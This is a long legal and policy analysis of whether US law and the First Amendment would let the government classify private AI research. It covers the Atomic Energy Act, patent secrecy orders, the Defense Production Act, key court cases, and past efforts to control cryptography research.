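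Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need new legislation to restrict AI research. They cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic or political importance. They accept that emergency powers might support restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency.

### How a contract brings private work inside

The order could apply to the laboratory's work if the laboratory agreed to work for the government. Suppose the NSA hires it to train a code-breaking model using the cheaper method. The NSA would write security requirements into the contract and give the laboratory a document listing the classified elements of the work. *Classification*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for companies with classified contracts (current in July 2026), would require the laboratory to follow that document.

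Laboratory staff would then do much of the classifying themselves. They could not decide that something new was secret, but anyone who summarised or built on classified material would have to mark the new document the same way. Officials call this derivative classification, and it can spread secrecy a long way through a company. If the NSA told staff about a weakness in a foreign cipher, their notes on how to exploit it would be classified from the first draft. If a colleague used those notes to improve a commercial model, the write-up could be classified too.

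The training method is a harder case. The code-breaking model, and any changes staff made to the method for the NSA, would be work produced for the government. But the laboratory had already developed the original method with its own money, and federal agencies generally limit their demands for data that companies paid to develop. The original method would probably stay outside the order unless the contract gave the government a share in it.

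Taking a classified contract does not expose all of a company's other research to classification. Under the contractor rule, information from outside the contract is eligible only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received. The government must also own at least part of it, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. A method that an agency and a laboratory paid for together could therefore be eligible if it also incorporated such classified information.

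A contractor can usually keep marking its discovery as company property while an agency decides whether to classify it. A contractor that thinks the agency has classified too much can file a written challenge, and can appeal to the panel of officials if the agency has not answered within 120 days. It must protect the information until the dispute is over.

Agencies have also had to plan for private information that they would like to classify but can't. NASA's rule *Proprietary information* covers material that companies submit to the agency, such as research proposals. If NASA funds a proposal, officials can treat it like other information that may need classification. If NASA rejects a proposal but thinks it would deserve classification under government jurisdiction, officials should explain to the company why it ought to protect the information, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive.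 The company may ignore this advice. The NSA made a similar request in 2026 when it asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research.

A laboratory can avoid all this by turning down the contract, but that could become more expensive as the government buys more AI. DiMolfetta reported that Trump sought closer partnerships in a June 2026 memo. Those partnerships could bring more research under classified contracts without any change in the law.

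Federally funded university research falls under a different policy, National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and tells agencies to leave those results unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that needs to control results for national security should classify them, and may impose lesser restrictions only if a statute provides for them. President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

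The directive would not help the private laboratory, because it covers federally funded research and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. A university team that found the same method with a federal grant and planned to publish it would have a much better claim to protection. An agency could still classify the team's work if it met the conditions in the executive order. The directive would mainly prevent the agency from quietly asking for changes to the paper as a condition of the grant.

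### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make private research secret even if the government has no stake in it. The Act's secret category, Restricted Data, means "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). It also includes data on producing special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using that material to produce energy. The government can declassify information to remove it from the category. Because the definition depends on the data's subject, it applies equally to data produced by a weapons laboratory, a company or a student.

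Under the Energy Department's rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the public would be able to learn that a decision had been made, although the notice need not reveal any details.

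This formal step is in tension with the idea that nuclear information is born secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026, people should still presume that new information is classified if it fits the definition, until the department's Director of Classification decides. A private researcher who worked out a bomb design would be unwise to publish it, even if the Secretary had not yet written a letter.

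Most AI research falls well outside the definition. The laboratory's training method is not data about nuclear weapons, even if someone could later use a cheaply trained model to help design one. Better computers and mathematics also help weapons designers. The Energy Department's rules presume that mathematics, engineering, physics and other basic sciences are unclassified.

The department also cannot classify new information just because it fits the definition. Officials must reasonably expect its release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". They have to consider whether the information would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, whether experts already know it, and whether publishing it would benefit the public, including through economic growth. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify it.

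A model's answers are more likely to qualify as Restricted Data than the method used to train it. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. They rely on a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had worked from public material, and they think there is a "high chance" that the law would treat such an answer the same way.

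That conclusion seems too broad for nuclear facts that are already common knowledge. The Energy Department would have no reason to classify a textbook account of fission that a model repeats. The situation is much closer to the 1979 case when a model combines scattered facts into a working design or infers an unpublished detail of a warhead.

The criminal penalties also depend on intent. A person who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that prosecutors could cite a company's own warnings about nuclear risks as evidence that it had such reason. If courts accepted that argument, companies would have a reason to stop publishing these warnings.

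The government could intervene before a crime occurs. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act. Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could use a subpoena to examine a suspect model's outputs.

They are less certain about the model itself. They suggest that downloadable weights might be born secret, but also that this might apply only to the weights responsible for the nuclear information. Limiting secrecy to those weights would be hard because a neural network usually spreads what it has learned across many weights, and engineers cannot reliably remove one subject without affecting the rest. A company might therefore have to withhold the whole model to protect a small part of it.

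A more ordinary commercial case could arise in uranium enrichment. The Energy Department presumes that most information about civilian power reactors, except enrichment technology, is unclassified. It presumes that the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. If a nuclear fuel start-up used an AI system to design a better enrichment process, the design could be Restricted Data even though neither the start-up nor the AI developer had seen a government secret.

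Companies may struggle to find out whether their models have revealed Restricted Data. People with access to such data are not allowed to confirm that suspected nuclear secrets in public sources are accurate or classified, because doing so could help an adversary. A government expert who saw a worrying answer from a public chatbot might therefore be unable to tell the developer's uncleared employees whether it was correct. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing models. They are especially concerned about downloadable models and about AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing their own research.

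In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have ended its nuclear classification regulations after five years unless officials extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but left open a separate proposal with the same aim. The Atomic Energy Act would remain in force even if the regulations expired.

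### Patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act also covers private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents first considers whether publishing an invention in which the government has no property interest might harm national security. If it might, the Commissioner lets the Defense Department and other defence agencies inspect the application, and everyone who sees it signs a dated record.

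If one of those agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" be harmful. Government funding can therefore make a secrecy order easier to obtain, as well as making classification possible.

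A secrecy order lasts up to a year. The Commissioner must renew it for another year whenever the agency behind it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the law sets no maximum number of renewals. Orders in force during a war continue until a year after the fighting ends, and those in force during a national emergency declared by the President continue until six months after it ends. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* was still in force in July 2026.

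If the laboratory applied for a patent on its training method, the Defense Department could therefore have the method kept secret even if it had not funded the research. The U.S. Code's *Penalty* makes it a crime to wilfully disclose the invention without permission while knowing about the secrecy order. After such a disclosure, the Patent Office could also declare the invention abandoned, and the laboratory would lose any claim to compensation.

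Compensation can cover both the harm from the order and the government's use of the invention. The laboratory could claim it once the Patent Office said that the patent application would have succeeded without the order. If the laboratory and the agency could not agree on a sum, the agency could pay up to 75% of what it considered fair, and the laboratory could sue for more. The Patent Office decides applications slowly, so other laboratories might have found an even cheaper method before any money arrived.

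The laboratory can avoid this procedure by keeping its method a trade secret, because officials cannot use the act to demand a company's unpatented research.

The laboratory could not get around the act by applying for a patent in another country. Under the U.S. Code's *Filing of application in foreign country*, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply abroad, unless they applied at home at least six months earlier. But this restriction does not stop the laboratory from posting a paper online.

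Some AI companies do apply for patents, so the act could affect them. A start-up might want a patent to show investors, or a large company might patent a method before anyone realised its military value. But the act would rarely apply to other parts of frontier research. A company would not usually patent a finding that a model can break a particular cipher, or each new set of weights, which it can protect by keeping the files secret.

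### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President power over private industry for national defence. The President can require a company to fill government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and can direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. The act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

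Officials might use the act to learn about the laboratory's method or to get priority for a model trained with it. Neither would make the method secret. The act does restrict disclosure of information that a company provides in confidence, but this restriction protects the company from careless officials and doesn't stop the company from publishing.

On a more aggressive reading of the act, the government might argue that its power to allocate "materials" lets it decide who may receive a training method, because the act's definition of materials includes technical information needed to use them. That would go far beyond directing scarce steel or computer chips to defence factories. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would have good reason to demand clearer authority from Congress.

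The government might also try to force the laboratory into classified work with a priority order. Anything the laboratory then produced for the government could meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526. But the Commerce Department's rules on priority orders generally let a company refuse an order for something it does not normally supply. A laboratory that sells access to models could say it does not sell its training methods. Officials also could not give classified instructions to staff who lacked clearances.

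Most of the act's powers are temporary. In 2018 Congress renewed them until 30 September 2025, so officials could use them in late 2026 only if Congress had extended them again.

### What an AI secrecy law would have to define

Congress could create a new secrecy category for AI, subject to the constitutional limits on restricting speech. Mark and Scher describe a scheme based on the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published that research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. They use the scheme as an example of how to restrict dangerous AI and do not specifically endorse prioritizing it over other policies.

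A law that let the government classify a company's AI research would first need to define the research it covered. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress could name weapons, reactors and particular materials. AI has no equivalent of plutonium, and the methods that make a model better at hacking may also make it better at translation.

Congress could define the research by computing power, for instance by covering models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Inspectors could check that fairly easily, but better training methods would let equally capable models fall below the limit, as they would under the draft treaty to halt AI research. With the laboratory's method, a model that used to need 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵, and the law would no longer cover it.

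Defining the research by what a model can do would focus more directly on the danger. Executive Order 14409 already uses a cyber capability threshold to select models for voluntary testing. But a new training method has no hacking ability itself. The laboratory might not know what the method could produce until it had trained and tested a large model, and by then dozens of employees might have learned the method.

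A third approach would cover any method that makes powerful AI much cheaper. This would include the laboratory's discovery, but it could also include better chips, cleaner training data and many university papers on statistics. Congress would have to decide how large a cost reduction must be to be covered, and researchers would have to estimate the reduction from their own work before discussing it with colleagues.

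The present nuclear rules answer several other questions that Congress would face, but their answers would not transfer easily to AI.

| Question | Present rule for nuclear information | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| When does secrecy begin? | At creation, if the information fits the definition | A researcher may not recognise an important method until after a large test |
| Who decides about private work? | The Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary, in writing | Two officials could not review a steady flow of results from every laboratory |
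| Which science stays open? | Mathematics, engineering and other basic sciences, as a general presumption | Training methods consist largely of mathematics and engineering |
| What counts against secrecy? | Public benefit, economic growth and wide existing knowledge, among other things | Almost every useful AI method has commercial value |
| When does secrecy end? | When officials declassify the information, with no automatic date | Better methods may replace a secret one within months |

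Congress would also have to decide what happens when an AI system makes the discovery. An automated experiment could produce a restricted method overnight and save it on a server that foreign employees can read. Under a born-secret law, the company might be holding classified information on an unapproved computer before anyone knew the method existed. The law would need to give companies time to find and report such results without being punished.

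Mark and Scher warn that the normal process for making federal regulations may be too slow to keep up with AI research. Congress could let an agency add methods to a restricted list quickly, but rivals would learn from a public list which methods were worth looking for. If the list were secret, researchers would have to guess what they were allowed to publish.

A narrower law could follow the Invention Secrecy Act but not require a patent application. Companies would report certain discoveries to an agency, which could order secrecy for a year at a time and compensate them for the damage. The reporting duty would cover discoveries kept as trade secrets, which the present law misses. The law would be expensive, because the government might owe a laboratory much of what it could have earned by licensing a method that cut training costs by 90%.

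This narrower law would work badly if several laboratories were close to the same discovery, because an order would bind only the first laboratory. To stop a second from publishing the method before reporting it, officials would have to warn that laboratory, and a useful warning would reveal at least part of what the first had found.

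## Would the Constitution allow it?

If Congress passed a secrecy law for AI, the Constitution would probably let the government enforce it against a few very dangerous findings, but not against AI research in general. The main obstacle is the First Amendment. No court is known to have ruled on the classification of AI research. The closest cases involve a secret history of the Vietnam War, an article about the hydrogen bomb, and encryption software.

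### The Pentagon Papers test

A prior restraint stops people from speaking, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes them afterwards. In June 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). It said that courts must presume a prior restraint to be unconstitutional, and that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying one.

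The test lawyers now cite comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret. He still voted for the newspapers, because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Under this test, the government cannot block publication by showing only a serious risk of harm.

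Other justices in the majority were stricter. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could never stop the press from publishing news. William Brennan would allow an order only if publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He suggested that the government might also be justified, even in peacetime, in suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

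White's vote depended partly on the lack of any law from Congress authorising such orders, so a specific AI secrecy law would put the government in a better position than it had in 1971. White also warned that the newspapers might still face prosecution after publishing, and pointed to a statute that makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and code-breaking. But that statute covers only information that an agency has already restricted, so it would not cover a cipher weakness that a company had found and never reported.

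### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts have rarely found that the government met this test. The best-known example began in February 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

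In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that no public source described. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, supported this view in a sworn statement. Warren accepted that nobody could build the bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But only five countries had the weapon at the time, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get it sooner.

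The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case, but Warren saw important differences. The Pentagon Papers described events that were at least three years old, and he thought the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Act also specifically restricted the kind of information in Morland's article. Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. He also thought the public could debate nuclear secrecy without knowing the technical details.

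Warren offered to appoint five mediators, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists. The New Zealand newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* says his last plea for voluntary restraint failed. He then barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages. As far as he knew, no American court had ever issued such an order against a publication.

The injunction also limited what the editors could say about the case. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that he could not discuss the article's contents or hint at them. He could not confirm or deny material that others had published. This made it hard for him to explain the dispute to the public.

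Others soon published similar information. The magazine asked the court to lift the injunction because the article's main ideas were already public, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin noted in a later ruling. The injunction stayed in place until another newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter about how the bomb worked. The government then dropped its case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, and his ruling does not bind other courts.

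The case is the government's best precedent for stopping private research, but Warren seems to have applied Stewart's test loosely. He concluded that publication would cause immediate and irreparable damage, but reasoned that the article "could" help a country build a bomb faster. An appeals court might have demanded more certainty. It might also have agreed with him, since he wrote that many in the press feared it would.

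### Computer code as speech

In two lawsuits over encryption, courts considered whether computer code counts as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, a paper about it, and instructions in English. Source code is the text that programmers write and read. Other software turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, the department said the paper did not need one.

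In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but the majority replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it has a practical function.

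It also found serious faults in the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They faced no deadline once an application went to the President, and a researcher could not challenge the final decision in court. But the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the case did not test that exception.

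The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. An article in Lawfare says the State Department settled with him, but the Clearinghouse's account, which draws on the court docket, seems more reliable. Lawfare adds that other courts still often cite the 1999 opinion, although it has no legal force.

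Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had more lasting success. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but said an electronic version would need one if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

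The Sixth Circuit also said that judges should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed this test. Officials had just changed the rules, so the court sent the case back to the trial court.

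The ruling in Junger's favor binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### Papers, code, weights and answers

Suppose the laboratory that cut its training costs by 90% wants to publish a paper about its method. The First Amendment strongly protects research papers, though Mark and Scher think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work. The government would argue that the paper could help China build dangerous AI. But any damage would depend on whether Chinese researchers could use the method, what they built with it, and what their government did next. Officials would probably struggle to prove that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm.

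The government would have a much stronger case against a paper that explained how to break a cipher banks use. Criminals might be able to use the method within days, and nobody could make it secret again. A judge might still let the laboratory publish a warning without the technical details, much as Warren let The Progressive publish everything except certain passages.

The laboratory's source code would probably count as speech too, but the government could restrict it more easily than the paper. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often allowed restrictions on what software does. One court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, and others have upheld limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns. A court could let the laboratory explain its training method in a paper but stop it from releasing a program that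 carries out the method.

Courts have even less guidance on model weights. Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment covers them, because people do not use billions of separate numbers to communicate ideas. They compare weights to object code, which is reasonable because both are mainly instructions for a machine. But the majority in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on object code. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it, which overstates how much the case supports their argument.

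Others want courts to treat AI models more like speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same free speech concerns as those rules did (EFF). The policy analyst Dean Ball wants test cases to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. Ball says the national security implications will make such cases difficult (quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

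The purpose of sharing the weights could matter. A university team that publishes weights for others to study has a fairly good claim to be communicating its research. A company that keeps its weights on private servers communicates nothing through them, so an order to keep them secret would restrict little speech. But if the order also forced the company to stop running the model, customers would lose access to the model's answers.

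Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. A model has no speech rights of its own, but people have a right to receive information, and the Supreme Court has applied that right even to foreign propaganda. A rule against answers on a particular subject, such as biological weapons, would have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason for the rule and must limit speech no more than it needs to.

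Strict scrutiny is demanding, but it does not always require proof of immediate harm. In 2010, the Supreme Court let the government stop an aid group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the same reasoning to help the government restrict models that could help people make biological weapons. A model's answer containing a working nuclear bomb design would be even easier to restrict, because the Atomic Energy Act already covers it.

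### Licensing models or classifying research

Mark and Scher conclude that the government could defend licensing AI models more easily than classifying AI research. Under a licensing system, companies would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. If courts treated the models as speech, the system would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The Ninth Circuit found much the same protections missing from the encryption rules.

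Classification would face Stewart's much stricter test, because it would forbid researchers to share their findings. Mark and Scher note that officials in the 1979 case had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI and found no clear precedent for stopping speech because of a speculative danger, even human extinction. They advise Congress to avoid broad bans on research and to restrict only findings that would meet Stewart's test.

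Scher also helped draft the treaty to halt dangerous AI research, so these doubts come from a supporter of restrictions. Mark and Scher call classification a sound policy and see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for it. But Warren's ruling is the only one to address directly whether the act's born-secret rule violates the First Amendment, so the rule's long survival is weak evidence of how the Supreme Court would treat a similar AI law.

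A law that punished researchers only after they published would avoid some of these problems, because judges usually apply the strictest rules on prior restraint only to orders that stop speech in advance. But if it singled out AI research, it would still restrict speech because of its subject, so it would probably face strict scrutiny.

Patent secrecy orders raise similar questions, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether one can constitutionally silence an inventor who used only private money. The Damnjanovics' lawsuit against the Air Force was settled without such a ruling. An inventor could argue that the orders have the same faults as the encryption rules: a vague test of harm, unlimited renewals, and an appeal to an official instead of a judge. The government could reply that inventors choose to apply for patents and can claim compensation. That reply would not work for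 an AI law that also covered discoveries kept as trade secrets.

### Property, fair procedure and the power of agencies

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a trade secret can be property in this sense. If the government classified a model's weights and the company had to stop selling the model, the company could claim the value of the lost business. Officials might answer that they had only prevented a dangerous use of the model and taken nothing for themselves. Mark and Scher say that restrictions on releasing a model may require compensation, but they do not analyse the question further. Even if the company won, the government could usually keep the model classified as long as it paid.

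The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which normally means the government must give people notice, a hearing and an impartial decision before taking away something they have a right to. Judges weigh the importance of what a person would lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's needs. In an emergency, officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as when they seize diseased food. An AI company could face a further difficulty if the evidence against it was classified and its lawyers had no security clearances.

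Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to be a more immediate obstacle. In 2022, the Supreme Court used it to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation away from coal, saying that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change to the energy market. Mark and Scher think AI is just as important, since private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024. Judges also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws after another Supreme Court decision in 2024. Congress could overcome both obstacles by passing a clear law, but it could not remove the First Amendment limits that way.

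### Has the government avoided a test?

The government may have left AI research unclassified partly because officials fear losing in court. In the disputes over The Progressive and encryption, the government dropped its case or changed its rules before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. A defeat at the Supreme Court could also have weakened the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons.

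But these cases may have ended for other reasons. The injunction against The Progressive became pointless once a newspaper had published similar material. In Bernstein's case, the government asked for a rehearing after losing, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to avoid a ruling. None of the court opinions shows that officials gave up because they expected to lose.

Secrecy cases can also be awkward to bring, even when the government expects to win, because officials may have to reveal classified information to prove that someone leaked it. Quist writes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that prosecutors dropped some charges against Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, because they would have needed classified documents as evidence. Mark and Scher say that security officials often handle leaks internally for the same reason.

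There is also good evidence that courts usually defer to the government on national security. Quist reports that, as of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a ruling that rejected an agency's claim that documents were classified. One did so in 1995 in a case involving the FBI, but Quist calls that decision unique.

Those cases mostly concerned people who wanted the government to release its own records. A judge who turns down such a request leaves the person free to say anything they already know. An order against an AI laboratory would stop researchers from discussing their own discoveries, and judges have been much less willing to defer to officials who seek that kind of order. Justice Stewart believed the government about some of the Pentagon Papers and still ruled against it. The government might win a case about a working attack on a widely used cipher but would probably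 lose if it tried to suppress ordinary papers on training methods.

Officials may also benefit from leaving the law unsettled. The Ninth Circuit found evidence that some people in cryptography had begun to censor themselves because they feared their statements would hurt future licence applications. AI companies that want government contracts or worry about new export controls have similar reasons to be cautious. Because Anthropic paused its code-breaking research at the NSA's request, no court had to decide whether the agency could have ordered it to stop.

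## How did earlier attempts to make private science secret turn out?

The government has tried several times to restrict research or technology it did not own. It mostly failed with cryptography in the 1970s and 1990s, and it failed to keep two bird flu papers from being published in full in 2012. It succeeded with a laser process for enriching uranium, where a specific law gave it the authority and the owners did not object.

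### University cryptography in the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new ciphers, in a field that the NSA had largely had to itself. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium in 1977 with several papers on the subject. That July, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the society that the talks might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The warning was plausible. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials have applied export rules even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be listening.

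*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address in his letter but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would have to defend them, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written the letter without prompting from the NSA.

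The NSA did act officially against two inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order. It did not explain why, how long the order would last or whether Davida could appeal. The other order covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and a few other inventors in Seattle had planned to sell.

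The inventors protested, and newspapers took up the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

Neither order was a good test of whether the government can keep a new discovery secret, because much of what they covered was already known. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers who had not realised the material was already in print. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) rejected that excuse because the law makes the head of the agency responsible for such decisions.

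Inman personally approved the Nicolai order, against the advice of much of the NSA. According to a declassified agency history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the NSA's research and communications security staffs both thought the scrambler should stay unclassified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The staff who intercepted foreign communications disagreed, and Inman sided with them because he preferred to "err on the side of national security".

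### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

In October 1978, after the two orders were lifted, Inman gave Science magazine the first press interview by any NSA director. He indicated that the agency would like authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over nuclear information. In a speech the following January, he said that unrestricted publication could help foreign governments improve their ciphers and might expose the principles behind America's own.

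The controls he proposed were narrower than the born-secret rule because they would cover only a "central core" of information likely to cause discernible harm. The government would have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets, and compensate anyone who lost money. These safeguards would have answered some of the objections that judges later raised to the encryption export rules.

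Congress did not pass such a law. By March 1980, Inman was telling a House subcommittee that controls would not work unless the researchers agreed to them. That December, the full House Committee on Government Operations reported that it had found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. It also warned that regulations or agreements could give cryptography that status if Congress did not get involved.

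The NSA had some influence through research grants. In August 1980, the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not pay for parts of a proposed project. The NSA wanted to fund those parts itself. Adleman refused the agency's money because he worried about what would happen if it tried to classify the results.

The NSF approved the grant in December, but added conditions requiring Adleman to report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same language in a grant for Ronald Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, and negotiated different wording. According to Wallerstein, the institute was already routinely sending its cryptography results to the NSA.

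Meanwhile, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a nine-member group to look for a compromise. Its members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected the idea. Without security clearances, they felt unable to judge whether so much secrecy was necessary, and thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

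Under the system they recommended, authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, three chosen by the President's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Nobody had to take part or accept the advice. Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, fearing it would lead to compulsory review.

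By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It thought two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but does not say what the authors changed. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was probably seeing a large share of them.

It is hard to know how much the review achieved. The NSA may have objected so rarely because the papers posed little danger. Inman had told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea academic researchers had produced, though he expected them to catch up within a decade. The agency also worried that an author might send it a "blockbuster" paper already on its way to publication, which the voluntary system had no way to stop.

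### Encryption products in the 1990s

By the 1990s, the ideas behind strong encryption were in textbooks, and the government was trying to control the products that used them. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decrypt them. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that technology companies and security researchers strongly opposed the chip.

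Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip would send a short block of data that officials could use to identify the chip, fetch the two halves of its key and decrypt the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to get around this. The receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but officials could not use the false block to decrypt it.

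Castro says the flaw showed that the government's safeguards could create security weaknesses. But this one mainly hurt the government, because it let callers use a strong official cipher without giving officials a way to decrypt their calls.

The chip was also hard to sell. Its cipher was classified until 1998, so most buyers could not check it for themselves, and they could buy other encryption products without government-held keys. The administration eventually abandoned the plan.

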